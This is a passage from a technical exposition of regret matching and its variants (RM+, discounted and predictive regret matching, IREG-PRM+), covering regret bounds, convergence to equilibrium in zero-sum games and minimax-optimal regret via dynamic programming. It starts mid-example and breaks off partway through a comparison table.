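The positive regrets add up to 7, so the player's next distribution is (1/7, 3/7, 3/7). The player has earned 2 in total, while the second and third actions would each have earned 5, so the regret is 3.

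### The bound

Write gₜ = u(xₜ, ℓₜ) for the regrets of round t. Blackwell's general proof needs the inner product of the new payoff with the direction away from S to be at most zero. In the regret game it is exactly zero, and Lazarsfeld derives this without any geometry. For every distribution x,

⟨x, u(x, ℓ)⟩ = ⟨x, ℓ⟩ − ⟨ℓ, x⟩·⟨x, 1⟩ = 0,

because the probabilities add up to one. The player earns the weighted average of the actions' payoffs, so the amounts by which the actions beat or trail the player cancel under the same weights. Under regret matching, xₜ₊₁ is a positive multiple of [Rₜ]⁺, hence

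⟨[Rₜ]⁺, gₜ₊₁⟩ = 0.

Kroer obtains the same identity by pairing actions. For each pair i and j, the inner product contains ℓ(i) − ℓ(j) with weight [R(i)]⁺·x(j) and ℓ(j) − ℓ(i) with weight [R(j)]⁺·x(i). If x is proportional to [R]⁺, the two weights are equal and the terms cancel. In round 3 of the table, for example, the inner product is (2, 2, 0) · (−1, 1, 3) = 0.

The bound follows from tracking the length of [R]⁺. In each coordinate, the positive part of Rₜ + gₜ₊₁ is no larger in size than [Rₜ]⁺ + gₜ₊₁, so

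‖[Rₜ₊₁]⁺‖² ≤ ‖[Rₜ]⁺ + gₜ₊₁‖² = ‖[Rₜ]⁺‖² + ‖gₜ₊₁‖².

The cross term is missing because of the orthogonality. If the payoffs lie in an interval of length L, every entry of gₜ₊₁ is between −L and L, so ‖gₜ₊₁‖² is at most nL². After T rounds ‖[R_T]⁺‖² is at most T·nL². The regret is the largest entry of R_T, which cannot exceed the length of the positive part, so

Regret(T) ≤ L√(nT), and Regret(T)/T ≤ L√n/√T.

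The proof also shows that the total regret is at most √(‖g₁‖² + … + ‖g_T‖²), a bound that depends on the actual payoffs. A round in which all actions have the same payoff adds nothing to it. In the example, the squared lengths of g₁, g₂ and g₃ are 6, 10 and 11, so the bound is √27 ≈ 5.2. The cruder bound with L = 4 is 12, and the true regret is 3.

### Scale, and actions with negative regret

Since regret matching has no learning rate, the player does not need to know L or T in advance. The bound holds after every round, while the exponential-weights bound from Hartline's analysis requires an ε that depends on T.

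Rescaling all payoffs by the same positive factor multiplies every regret by that factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) list this property among the rule's attractions in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*. Exponential weights with a fixed ε lacks it. With ε = 0.01, an advantage of one euro multiplies an action's weight by 1.01, but if the player counts in cents, the same advantage multiplies it by 1.01¹⁰⁰, about 2.7. Adding a constant to all payoffs in a round also leaves regret matching's probabilities unchanged, because the player's earnings rise by the same constant.

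Regret matching gives no probability to an action whose accumulated regret is zero or negative, whereas exponential weights gives every action positive probability. This keeps the player from taking clearly bad actions, but it can make the player slow to switch to an action that has improved. Suppose the payoff vector for two actions is (1, 0) for 100 rounds and (0, 1) for the next 100. After the first half, the second action's regret is −99.5. It then rises by 1 per round and becomes positive only after round 200, so the player takes the first action throughout the second half and earns nothing there. The regret guarantee still holds, since the player earns 99.5 in total and either fixed action would have earned 100. RM+ removes this delay by resetting negative regrets to zero after every round.

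### The cost of many actions

With n actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the regret-matching bound falls to 0.01 after 10,000·n rounds. Hartline's bound for exponential weights, also called Hedge or multiplicative weights, reaches 0.01 after 40,000·ln n rounds. With three actions these are 30,000 and 44,000 rounds, but with 1,000 actions they are 10 million and 276,000. A better choice of ε and a sharper analysis cut the Hedge figure by a factor of eight, which makes its bound smaller than the regret-matching bound for every n.

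An opponent can make the √n factor appear in the actual regret, not only in the proof's bound, by first building up many small regrets. Suppose there are 100 actions, split into two halves that take turns paying 1 while the other half pays 0. The player's distribution stays nearly even, and after 10,000 rounds every action has a regret of about 50, so the regret vector R has length 500. From then on, only the first action pays. Each round's regrets are orthogonal to the positive part of R, so the vector turns toward the first action without getting shorter. After about 550 more rounds, the first action alone has a regret of about 500. That is an average of 0.047 per round, half the bound for regret matching, while the sharper Hedge bound over the same number of rounds is 0.015.

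### Drawing a single action

So far the player has earned the expected payoff ⟨ℓ, x⟩, but a driver has to choose one route. If the player instead draws an action a from x and earns ℓ(a), the regrets of the round are ℓ − ℓ(a)·1. Hart and Mas-Colell define regret matching with these regrets in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*.

The inner product with [R]⁺ is now zero only on average. In round 3 of the example, R was (2, 2, 0) and the payoff vector was (0, 2, 4). Drawing the first action gives regrets (0, 2, 4) and an inner product of 4, while drawing the second gives (−2, 0, 2) and −4. Each action has probability ½, so the expected inner product is zero, provided that the opponent fixes ℓ before seeing the draw. The recursion for the squared length then holds in expectation, and the expected regret is still at most L√(nT), because the mean of a quantity never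 exceeds the square root of its mean square. Hart and Mas-Colell state that, with probability one, the average regret is at most zero in the limit.

Even with sampling, the player must learn the whole payoff vector after each round, including how long the other routes would have taken. Hart and Mas-Colell sketch a variant for a player who sees only the payoff of the chosen action. It estimates what an alternative would have earned by using the rounds in which the player did take it, and corrects for how likely each action was.

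### Hannan, Blackwell, and Hart and Mas-Colell

James Hannan published no-regret strategies in 1957 in which the player responds each round with a smoothed version of the best reply to the distribution of the opponent's past moves, as Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010) explain in *A Conversation with James Hannan*. Without the smoothing, the strategy is fictitious play, which for a single player is the same as following the leader. Hannan's procedures had an average regret of order 1/√T, uniformly over the opponent's moves, according to Gilliland in *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision Problems*. Blackwell had derived a no-regret strategy from the approachability theorem in another 1956 paper.

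Few people knew the details of Hannan's results until the 1990s, partly because of his cryptic style and notation, according to Gilliland and Ramamoorthi. By then other researchers had reinvented similar strategies for choosing among forecasters. As an army weather forecaster in the Second World War, Hannan had sometimes searched the records for days like the current one and predicted whatever had followed them.

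In the main procedure of Hart and Mas-Colell's paper, a player tends to repeat the last action and switches to others according to regrets for the rounds in which the player took that same action. This leads a group of players to a correlated equilibrium. The rule now called regret matching is simpler and uses one regret per action. It appears in the paper's discussion, where Hart and Mas-Colell omit the proof because it resembles an earlier one.

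In their next paper, *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies* (1999, journal version 2001), Hart and Mas-Colell study which functions of the average vector of these simpler regrets give no-regret rules. They choose a function P of that vector and play the actions in proportion to its partial derivatives. The rule is no-regret if, whenever some regret is positive, the derivatives are continuous and the mixture is a better reply, meaning that it would have earned more than the player did if used in every past round. In the example, (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) would have earned 33/7 ≈ 4.7 over the three rounds, compared with the player's 2. The mixture need not be the best reply, which would have earned 5.

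If P is the Euclidean length of the regret vector's positive part, which is the vector's distance to S, the result is regret matching. Replacing the Euclidean length with a p-norm, for any p above 1, gives probabilities proportional to the positive regrets raised to the power p − 1. As p grows, the weight concentrates on the action with the largest regret, and the limit is fictitious play. As p approaches 1, the limit is equal weight on every action with positive regret. Neither limit is a no-regret rule, and in both the player's distribution can jump when the regrets change slightly.

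In Hart and Mas-Colell's counterexample for equal weights, the opponent chooses which of two actions pays 1 in each round, and the other pays 0. The opponent picks the second action whenever the first has positive regret, and the first action otherwise. In the first case both regrets are positive, so the player splits evenly and earns ½. In the second case the player takes the second action and earns nothing. The first case makes up two thirds of the rounds in the long run, so the player averages ⅓ per round, while the second action would have averaged ⅔. Regret matching gives little weight to an action with little positive regret, so the opponent could not exploit it in this way.

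Hart and Mas-Colell also prove that any rule that meets both conditions must take the player's own earnings into account. Smooth fictitious play, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proposed in 1995, ignores them and guarantees only that the average regret ends up below a small constant that the player chooses in advance.

### Regret never falls below zero

Regret matching never ends up with negative regret if it starts with equal probabilities and the player earns the expected payoff, although other methods of play can. The proof again uses the orthogonality.

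As long as all actions have paid the same as each other in every round, R is zero and the player plays them with equal probability. In the first round with unequal payoffs, some action pays more than the player's average, so its accumulated regret becomes positive. From then on, some action always has positive accumulated regret, because in each later round the player takes only such actions, and their regrets in that round average to zero under the player's probabilities. At least one of them therefore has a regret of zero or more in that round, so its accumulated regret stays positive. The player's regret is the largest entry of R, so it never drops below zero.

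The length of [R]⁺ cannot shrink either. For actions with positive regret, the new entry of [R]⁺ is at least the old entry plus the round's regret, so

⟨[Rₜ]⁺, [Rₜ₊₁]⁺⟩ ≥ ⟨[Rₜ]⁺, [Rₜ]⁺ + gₜ₊₁⟩ = ‖[Rₜ]⁺‖²,

and the inner product on the left is at most the product of the two lengths. In the example the squared lengths are 4, 8 and 19. The average regret still goes to zero, but only because the player divides by a growing number of rounds.

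The equal start matters because some other starts can make every regret negative. If a player with two actions starts by taking the first for certain and the payoff vector is (1, 0), the regrets are (0, −1). Neither is positive, so the player falls back on equal probabilities. If the next payoff vector is (0, 1), the player earns ½ and R becomes (−½, −½). Any start that gives every action some probability prevents the regrets from all becoming negative.

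A driver would benefit from negative regret, which regret matching rules out. In a Markov decision process, however, this lower bound of zero is useful. The payoff vector in a state can consist of Q-values, which depend on how the player acts in later states, and Bellman's equation uses the largest Q-value. The player's average payoff can approximate that maximum only if it is close to the largest average Q-value, neither much below nor much above it. Li and colleagues point out that an earlier method for planning by no-regret play converges only with algorithms whose regret goes to zero in absolute value. Regret matching from an equal start meets this requirement because its average regret always lies between 0 and L√n/√T.

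## Regret matching as online optimisation, and its faster versions

Regret matching solves a repeated decision by treating it as an approachability game. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan showed that a player can also solve any approachability game with a no-regret algorithm. Other researchers have since used this result to connect regret matching with the standard algorithms of online optimisation, which led to several faster versions of the rule.

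### Two reductions

In each round of online linear optimisation, the player picks a point θ from a closed convex set D, a vector v arrives, and the player earns ⟨θ, v⟩. Regret is what the best fixed point of D would have earned minus what the player earned. If D is the simplex and v is the payoff vector, this is the repeated decision with n actions.

Suppose the target set of an approachability game is a cone C, meaning that C contains every non-negative multiple of each of its points. The polar cone C° consists of all vectors θ with ⟨θ, z⟩ ≤ 0 for every z in C, so each nonzero θ in C° defines a halfspace {z : ⟨θ, z⟩ ≤ 0} that contains C. If C is the no-regret region, where no coordinate is positive, C° is the non-negative orthant.

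To approach C, the player lets a no-regret algorithm choose which halfspace to force:

1. The algorithm picks θₜ among the vectors in C° of length at most 1.
2. The player plays a forcing action for {z : ⟨θₜ, z⟩ ≤ 0}.
3. The payoff vₜ of the round arrives, and the player passes it on to the algorithm.

The forcing action guarantees that ⟨θₜ, vₜ⟩ ≤ 0, so the algorithm never earns more than zero in total. The distance from the average payoff to C equals the largest value of ⟨θ, average payoff⟩ over all the θ that the algorithm could pick. That is what the best fixed θ would have earned per round. Hence

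distance after T rounds ≤ Regret(T)/T,

where the regret is the algorithm's. Blackwell's own strategy always uses the θ that would have earned the most so far, which makes it a case of follow the leader. Follow the leader can have large regret, but the player here only needs the best fixed θ to have earned little, and the forcing actions ensure that. If the target is bounded and not a cone, Abernethy and colleagues add one constant coordinate to the payoff and use the cone over the target.

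The other reduction starts from an online linear optimisation problem on a bounded set D and solves it with an approachability algorithm. Up to scaling, Abernethy and colleagues use the game with payoff

u(x, ℓ) = (−⟨ℓ, x⟩, ℓ),

where x is the player's point in D and ℓ the vector that arrives. The target C consists of all pairs (s, w) with s + ⟨w, k⟩ ≤ 0 for every k in D. For the average payoff, s + ⟨w, k⟩ is the average amount by which the fixed point k would have beaten the player, so the average lies in C exactly when no fixed point would have done better. The response condition holds, because a player who knew ℓ could choose the best x in D against it. Finally, (1, k) belongs to the polar cone of C for every k, so the average regret against k is at most √(1 + ‖k‖²) times the distance from C. An algorithm that drives the distance to zero is therefore no-regret on D.

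In June 2026, Lee and colleagues proved a similar equivalence between approachability and gradient equilibrium, which a player reaches if the average gradient of the losses goes to zero. If a forecaster predicts θₜ before seeing yₜ and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is θₜ − yₜ, so gradient equilibrium means that the forecasts are neither too high nor too low on average. Reaching gradient equilibrium is an approachability problem in which the payoff is the negative gradient and the target is the origin. Lee and colleagues also turn any algorithm for gradient equilibrium into one for approachability, and in both directions the error grows by at most a constant factor. Gradient equilibrium is a different goal from no regret, since a sequence of decisions can achieve either one without the other. Online gradient descent with a fixed step size reaches gradient equilibrium, and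 the reductions turn it into a no-regret algorithm that doesn't require the number of rounds or the size of the payoffs in advance.

### Where RM and RM+ come from

The most common algorithms for online linear optimisation are follow-the-regularised-leader and online mirror descent. With a squared-length penalty, follow-the-regularised-leader picks the θ in D that maximises

⟨v₁ + … + vₜ, θ⟩ − ‖θ‖²/(2η),

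where η is a step size. Mirror descent looks only at the latest vector and penalises distance from its previous point, so it maximises

⟨vₜ, θ⟩ − ‖θ − θₜ‖²/(2η).

Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability*, used both to choose the halfspaces in the regret game. D is then the whole non-negative orthant and vₜ is gₜ, the vector of the round's regrets. Each coordinate can be maximised separately, which gives

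- follow-the-regularised-leader: θₜ₊₁ = η·[Rₜ]⁺
- mirror descent: θₜ₊₁ = [θₜ + η·gₜ]⁺

The forcing action is θ divided by the sum of its entries. With follow-the-regularised-leader, this is regret matching. With mirror descent, let Q = θ/η. The player then updates Qₜ₊₁ = [Qₜ + gₜ]⁺ and plays in proportion to it, which is RM+. The step size η cancels in both cases, so neither rule has a parameter to tune. Oskari Tammelin introduced RM+ in 2014 as a heuristic change to regret matching, without deriving it from mirror descent.

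The reduction of Abernethy and colleagues limits θ to length 1. Under this limit, mirror descent would shrink its record whenever it became too long, and the result would no longer be RM+. Farina and colleagues therefore first had to extend the reduction to longer vectors.

Only the choice of halfspace in regret matching is follow-the-regularised-leader, although Li, Peng and Zhu describe regret matching itself that way in their work on Markov decision processes. If the player applied follow-the-regularised-leader directly to the simplex, the next distribution would depend only on the total payoff of each action, as it does for exponential weights. Regret matching also depends on what the player earned. Suppose the payoff vectors are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, ½). The regret vector is then (−½, ½) after the first round, (½, ½) after the second and (¼, ¾) after the third, so the next distribution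 is (¼, ¾). If the payoff vector is instead (⅓, ½) in all three rounds, the totals are the same, but regret matching moves to (0, 1) after the first round and stays there. According to Farina and colleagues, Waugh and Bagnell proved in 2015 that regret matching is equivalent to a close relative of follow-the-regularised-leader, but the result requires special step sizes, and the proof that they are valid relies on regret matching already being no-regret.

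### Why resetting helps after a switch

Keeping negative regrets instead of resetting them makes the most difference when the best action changes, for example when the payoff vector is (1, 0) for T rounds and (0, 1) for the next T.

| Rounds | Payoff vector | RM earns per round | Q before the round | RM+ plays | RM+ earns per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | ½ | (0, 0) | (½, ½) | ½ |
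| 2 to T | (1, 0) | 1 | (½, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| T + 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | (½, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| T + 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | (½, 1) | (⅓, ⅔) | ⅔ |
| T + 3 to 2T | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 4/3) | (0, 1) | 1 |

Regret matching earns T − ½ in total, because the second action's regret becomes positive only after the last round. RM+ earns 2T − 11/6. Either fixed action would have earned T, so regret matching has regret ½ and RM+ has regret 11/6 − T.

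RM+ has the same worst-case bound as regret matching. Resetting an entry to zero can only raise it, so each coordinate of Q is at least the corresponding true regret. The orthogonality argument still applies to Q, so its Euclidean norm is at most L√(nT) for payoffs in an interval of length L.

The same argument bounds the regret of RM+ over every stretch of rounds, a guarantee that regret matching lacks. Over any stretch, Q(i) rises by at least the sum of action i's regrets. Since Q(i) was not negative at the start, the regret against action i over the stretch is at most Q(i) at the end, which is at most L√(nT). In the example, regret matching has a regret of T over the second half alone.

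The large negative regret can also be a drawback. The early method for planning by no-regret play in a Markov decision process cannot rely on RM+, because the method needs the absolute value of the average regret to go to zero.

### Discounting and prediction

Discounted regret matching, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm proposed in 2019, gives old regrets less weight. After round t, the player multiplies the positive accumulated regrets by t^α/(t^α + 1) and the negative ones by t^β/(t^β + 1). Very large α and β leave the regrets almost unchanged, as in regret matching. A very negative β removes negative regrets, as in RM+. Brown and Sandholm recommend α = 1.5 and β = 0, so negative regrets halve every round and positive ones soon barely shrink. With these values, the second action's regret in the switching example never falls below −2, and the player switches to that action within a few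 rounds.

Predictive regret matching instead tries to anticipate the next payoff vector. Farina and colleagues obtained it by replacing mirror descent with its predictive version in the choice of halfspace. Let m be a prediction of the next payoff vector and x the last distribution. The player keeps the record Q exactly as in RM+, but plays in proportion to

[Q + m − ⟨m, x⟩·1]⁺.

The exact predicted regrets would use the next distribution instead of x, but that distribution depends on the prediction. The usual prediction is that the last payoff vector will repeat. The added term then equals the last round's regrets, so the player counts them twice when choosing a distribution but only once in the record. This rule is called PRM+. In the switching example, it plays (⅕, ⅘) in round T + 2, where RM+ plays (⅓, ⅔), and it earns 2T − 1.7 in total.

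Write vₜ for the predicted regrets of round t. The regret of PRM+ is at most

√2 · √(‖g₁ − v₁‖² + … + ‖g_T − v_T‖²).

If the predictions are accurate, the bound stays small however many rounds there are. If they are useless, it is still of order √T.

Farina and colleagues tested the rule on 18 benchmark games, using counterfactual regret minimisation, which runs a separate copy of the rule at each decision point. On Battleship and a pursuit-evasion game, the predictive method was ahead of the other methods by three to six orders of magnitude after 500 iterations, and by about ten orders of magnitude after 2,000. The predictions soon became extremely accurate in both games. On a poker endgame, where the average prediction error was about 10⁻³, the method was only slightly faster than its counterpart without prediction, and discounting was faster than both. Outside zero-sum games, Anagnostides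 and colleagues report that the predictive versions generally did worse than the plain ones.

### Why the average reaches equilibrium in self-play

These are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In the simplest kind, the row player picks a distribution x, the column player picks a distribution y, and the row player's payoff is xᵀAy for a fixed matrix A. The row player's payoff vector is Ay and the column player's is −Aᵀx. A pair (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The duality gap, the largest entry of Ay minus the smallest entry of Aᵀx, measures how far a pair is from equilibrium. It is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

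In self-play, both players use a no-regret rule against each other for T rounds. Their regrets are

row: maxᵢ (Ay₁ + … + Ay_T)(i) − (x₁ᵀAy₁ + … + x_TᵀAy_T)

column: (x₁ᵀAy₁ + … + x_TᵀAy_T) − minⱼ (Aᵀx₁ + … + Aᵀx_T)(j).

If we add the two regrets, the actual payoffs cancel. Dividing the sum by T leaves exactly the duality gap of the average strategies x̄ and ȳ, so these strategies approach equilibrium as fast as the sum divided by T goes to zero.

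Let A have rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), and let both players start with equal probabilities and use RM+. In the first round, the row player's payoff vector is (½, 0) and the column player's is (−½, 0). In the second round, the row player takes the first action for certain and the column player takes the second. Their payoff vectors are (−1, 1) and (−2, 1), and the column player earns 1. After two rounds, the row player's regret is 1¾ and the column player's is ¼, which add up to 2, or 1 per round. The average strategies are (¾, ¼) and (¼, ¾), and their duality gap is ½ − (−½) = 1.

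A large negative regret for one player speeds up the convergence of the average strategies only if the other player's regret stays small. The two regrets never sum to less than zero, because the duality gap is never negative. With regret matching or RM+, each regret is at most of order √T, so the duality gap of the average strategies falls at least as fast as 1/√T. Other first-order methods guarantee 1/T, the best possible rate for plain averages, but were slower in practice on large games.

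### A game on which prediction does badly

PRM+ does not close this gap between theory and practice. Farina and co-authors showed this in 2023 with a game whose matrix has the rows (3, 0, −3), (0, 3, −4) and (0, 0, 1). In equilibrium, the row player uses (1/12, 1/12, 5/6) and the column player uses (1/3, 5/12, 1/4). In numerical tests of PRM+ where both players update at the same time, the duality gap of the average strategies shrinks only at a rate of about 1/√T.

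Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, trace the trouble to the length of Q. For RM+, a round's regrets g change the distribution by roughly g divided by the sum of Q's entries, so a long Q acts like a small step size. The positive part of Q never gets shorter in RM or RM+, but it can in PRM+. For example, if Q is (1, 1) and a prediction moves the player entirely to the first action, a payoff vector of (1, 0) gives regrets of (0, −1). Q then becomes (1, 0), and its length falls from 1.41 to 1.

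This happens because the prediction was good, and it lowers the player's own regret. But the player's strategy changes more from round to round, which makes the other player's payoff vector harder to predict. In the 3×3 game, one player's regret becomes negative while the other player's predictions stay poor.

One remedy is to stop Q from becoming too small. The 2023 work introduced a smoothed version of PRM+ that keeps the sum of the entries above a fixed floor and reaches the 1/T rate, but requires tuning a step size. *A Faster Parameter-Free Regret Matching Algorithm* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tuning matters even on the 3×3 game. After 100,000 iterations, the duality gap with a step size of 0.1 was a tenth of the gap with 0.01 and a fifth of the gap with 1. The paper's version raises the floor by 1 whenever the prediction errors are too large compared with the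 movement of the regret vectors. It reaches the 1/T rate without tuning, but the starting floor and its increments are fixed numbers, so rescaling the payoffs changes how it plays.

### Keeping the regret vector from shrinking

Zhang and colleagues proposed IREG-PRM+ in October 2025. It guarantees that Q never becomes shorter, needs no tuning and, when Q starts at zero, makes the same choices if all payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number. In each round, each player does the following:

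1. Divide Q by the sum of its entries to get a tentative strategy.
2. Work out the payoff vector m against the other player's tentative strategy, and use it as the prediction.
3. Subtract from every entry of Q + m the number γ for which the positive part is exactly as long as Q was. Play in proportion to this positive part.
4. See the actual payoff vector ℓ. Add the regrets of the error ℓ − m to the vector Q + m − γ·1 and reset negative entries to zero.

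Finding γ takes time proportional to the number of actions. The third step leaves the length of Q unchanged by construction. In the fourth step, the added regrets are orthogonal to the positive part, as in ordinary regret matching, so the length cannot fall. Zhang and colleagues interpret the third step as running RM+ on the prediction, split into infinitely many tiny portions. Each portion moves Q at right angles to its current direction, so in the limit Q turns without getting longer.

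This version of prediction also works when m is the last payoff vector. In the switching example, it then already plays (0, 1) in round T + 2 and earns 2T − 3/2. The length of Q rises from 0.5 to 1.12 at the switch and stays there.

The 1/T rate follows from a bound with a negative term. A player's regret is at most a quantity of the size of the square root of the summed squared prediction errors, minus a positive multiple of the player's own squared movements from tentative to played strategies. The row player's prediction error is A times the column player's movement in that round, and vice versa. Let P be the sum of both players' squared movements over all rounds. Adding the two bounds gives, up to constants,

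0 ≤ sum of the regrets ≤ 1 + √P − P.

If P were very large, the right-hand side would be negative. P and both regrets therefore stay below constants that do not depend on T, and the duality gap of the average strategies is of order 1/T. Because P is bounded, at least one of the T rounds has a squared movement of order 1/T, and that round's strategies have a duality gap of order 1/√T. The constants depend on the game, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether constants that depend only on the number of actions would suffice.

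The methods were compared on six benchmark games, with one copy of the rule at each decision point: the 3×3 game, liar's dice, Kuhn and Leduc poker, and small versions of Goofspiel and Battleship. No method was best on all six. Zhang and colleagues counted evaluations of the game because IREG-PRM+ needs two per player in each round, while most other methods need one. IREG-PRM+ performed as well as PRM+ or better. For the average strategy, the discounted method kept a slight lead only in Leduc poker.

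They also tested a version of gradient descent whose step size shrinks as prediction errors accumulate, and it did about as well as IREG-PRM+. This suggests that much of regret matching's speed comes from a step size that adapts to the payoffs at each decision point, which gradient descent with a fixed step size lacks.

Sullins and Kash (2026) proved in *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* that the two evaluations per round are unnecessary, because the rates still hold if each player uses the last payoff vector as the prediction. But the prediction error then depends on how far the opponent moved since the previous round, and the negative term controls only part of that movement. They showed that the rest is small unless Q grows. If ρ and ρ′ are the lengths of Q before and after a round, the squared distance between the strategy played and the next tentative strategy is at most a constant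 times (ρ′ − ρ)/ρ′. Since both lengths stay bounded, the players cannot keep moving in this way. The result also covers alternating updates, in which one player updates first and the other responds to the new strategy.

Most practical solvers use alternating updates, but there was little theory about them. In *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) point out that alternating PRM+ still has no general convergence guarantee, even though a program with superhuman results in Fog of War chess relies on it. They found a simple change that guarantees convergence. The player adds only half of the last round's regrets to Q when choosing a distribution, and updates Q itself as in RM+. With alternating updates, the average then converges at rate 1/T, even though Q can become shorter. One half is the only fixed multiplier for which the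 inequality used in their proof holds for every bounded sequence of payoffs. On 15 benchmark games, the halved version reached a given accuracy sooner than alternating PRM+ in most comparisons.

### Convergence of the strategies themselves

These guarantees are for the average strategy, so a solver that relies on them has to store a second copy of the strategy, which takes a lot of memory in a large game. Using the last iterate, the strategy from the most recent round, would be simpler, but for RM and RM+ only the averages are guaranteed to converge in zero-sum games. There is a 3×3 game on which the last iterates of RM+ and PRM+ do not converge.

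In Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks, however, the last iterate of IREG-PRM+ converged very quickly. Li and Huang explained this in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (September 2026). They proved that in every zero-sum matrix game the last iterate converges to a single equilibrium, even if the game has many.

The length of each player's Q never falls, and the bound on P keeps it below a fixed number, so it converges. The effective step size therefore converges too. Any state that the players can keep returning to must then be one that a round of play leaves unchanged, and those states are exactly the equilibria. The strategies could still drift forever along a set of equilibria. To rule this out, Li and Huang consider the sum ⟨a, Q₁⟩ + ⟨b, Q₂⟩ for each equilibrium (a, b), where Q₁ and Q₂ are the players' records. This sum never falls and is bounded, so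 it also converges. If the strategies come arbitrarily close to (a, b) infinitely often, the sum's limit is the largest value that the lengths of Q₁ and Q₂ allow. The directions of Q₁ and Q₂ must then converge to those of a and b.

This result contains no speed. A linear rate means that the error shrinks by a constant factor in each round, which is much faster than 1/T. Li and Huang proved such a rate under two conditions. The first is that the equilibrium is unique, which is the case for almost all payoff matrices. The second limits the final step size. Let B be the payoff matrix with only the rows and columns that the equilibrium uses, minus the value of the game in every entry. Let σ be the largest factor by which B can stretch a vector, and let η = 1/√(c₁c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are the sums of the entries of the final Q₁ and Q₂. The condition is

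η·σ < 1.

Near the limit, the error associated with each singular value s of B (a factor by which B stretches along one of its main directions) changes by a factor of √(1 − q + q²) per round, where q = (ηs)². The error that shrinks most slowly sets the overall rate. The factor is smallest at q = ½, where it is about 0.87 and the error falls tenfold every 16 rounds. At q = 0.01, it is 0.995, and the same reduction takes about 460 rounds. If ηs is greater than 1, the factor also exceeds 1, and almost all nearby strategies move away from the limit.

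There is no proof that η always becomes small enough. Li and Huang expect Q to keep growing, and η to keep falling, until the condition holds. They tested this on 216 random games with 5, 20 or 50 actions per player and payoffs from three distributions. In 32 games, the gap became exactly zero after finitely many rounds. In each of the other 184, η·σ ended below 1, with a median of 0.79 and a maximum of 0.9985. For the 155 games with a measurable rate, the median ratio of measured to predicted rate was 1.000.

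They also constructed a family of games in which the condition can fail. The matrix has rows (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1 + λ, 1 − λ) and (−1, 1 − λ, 1 + λ). When the players start at zero, each player's second and third actions always have equal regret, so λ affects σ but not the play. In exact arithmetic, the players converge to a limit with η·σ > 1 for λ above about 2.05. In a computer run with λ = 2.5, however, rounding errors broke the symmetry after 50 rounds, and the players converged to a limit with η·σ = 0.75.

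For the version with one evaluation per round, Li and Huang found stricter limits in November in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026). The product η·σ must be below 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 if both players update at the same time, and below ⅔ if they alternate. Alternation also roughly doubles the speed when the steps are small. In 16 of Li and Huang's runs on 240 random games, alternating play settled at a point where η·σ was between the two limits. When they restarted these runs near that point, the strategies returned to it with alternating updates but moved away with simultaneous ones.

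The order of updates can determine whether the last iterate converges. Nguyen and colleagues constructed a matrix game for their half-prediction rule in which alternating updates converge to an equilibrium from the usual equal start. With simultaneous updates from the same start, the duality gap stays at or above a fixed positive number in the long run.

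## The best strategy for the regret game, found by dynamic programming

Approachability guarantees that the average regret goes to zero at a certain rate, but the regret may not be as small as possible. A player who knows how many rounds the game will last can do better with dynamic programming, which finds the strategy with the smallest worst-case regret, called the minimax-optimal regret.

### The recursion

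The final regret depends on the past only through the current regret vector R, so the state of this decision problem is R together with the number of rounds left, k. Let Wₖ(R) be the smallest final regret that the player can guarantee from that state. With no rounds left, W₀(R) is the largest entry of R. Before that,

Wₖ(R) = minₓ max_ℓ Wₖ₋₁(R + ℓ − ⟨ℓ, x⟩·1).

The player works backward from the last round, as with Bellman's equation, but assumes the worst payoff vector in each round instead of averaging over next states with known probabilities. The player therefore needs to know only the range of the payoffs and the number of rounds, not how the payoffs are generated. The minimax-optimal regret for T rounds is W_T(0), the value of the recursion with T rounds left and zero accumulated regret.

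Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014) use random rounding in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* to show that the opponent gains nothing from payoffs strictly between 0 and 1. If the opponent replaces a payoff of 0.3 by 1 with probability 0.3 and by 0 otherwise, the player's expected earnings stay the same, while the expected total of the best action never falls. The recursion therefore only needs to maximize over the finitely many vectors of zeros and ones.

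### Two actions and three rounds

With two actions, the state reduces to the gap g between their totals. A round in which both actions pay the same changes nothing, so the opponent always pays exactly one of them. Suppose the player gives the trailing action probability p. If the leader pays, the best total rises by 1 and the player earns 1 − p, so the regret rises by p. If the trailing action pays, the best total stays the same and the player earns p, so the regret falls by p. Let Vₖ(g) be the worst-case regret still to come with k rounds left. Then, for g > 0,

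Vₖ(g) = minₚ max{ Vₖ₋₁(g + 1) + p, Vₖ₋₁(g − 1) − p }.

The best p makes the two terms equal, which gives

p = ½·[Vₖ₋₁(g − 1) − Vₖ₋₁(g + 1)] and Vₖ(g) = ½·[Vₖ₋₁(g + 1) + Vₖ₋₁(g − 1)].

If the actions are tied, the player splits evenly and Vₖ(0) = ½ + Vₖ₋₁(1). For three rounds, the table takes a minute to fill in by hand:

| Rounds left | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
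| 2 | ½ | ¼ | 0 |
| 3 | ¾ | | |

The minimax-optimal regret is ¾. The player starts with an even split and gives the leader probability ¾ in the second round. In the third round, the player splits evenly again if the actions are tied, and otherwise takes the leader for certain. The payoffs (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) show the difference from regret matching:

| Round | Payoff vector | Regret matching plays | It earns | Optimal strategy plays | It earns |
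|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (½, ½) | ½ | (½, ½) | ½ |
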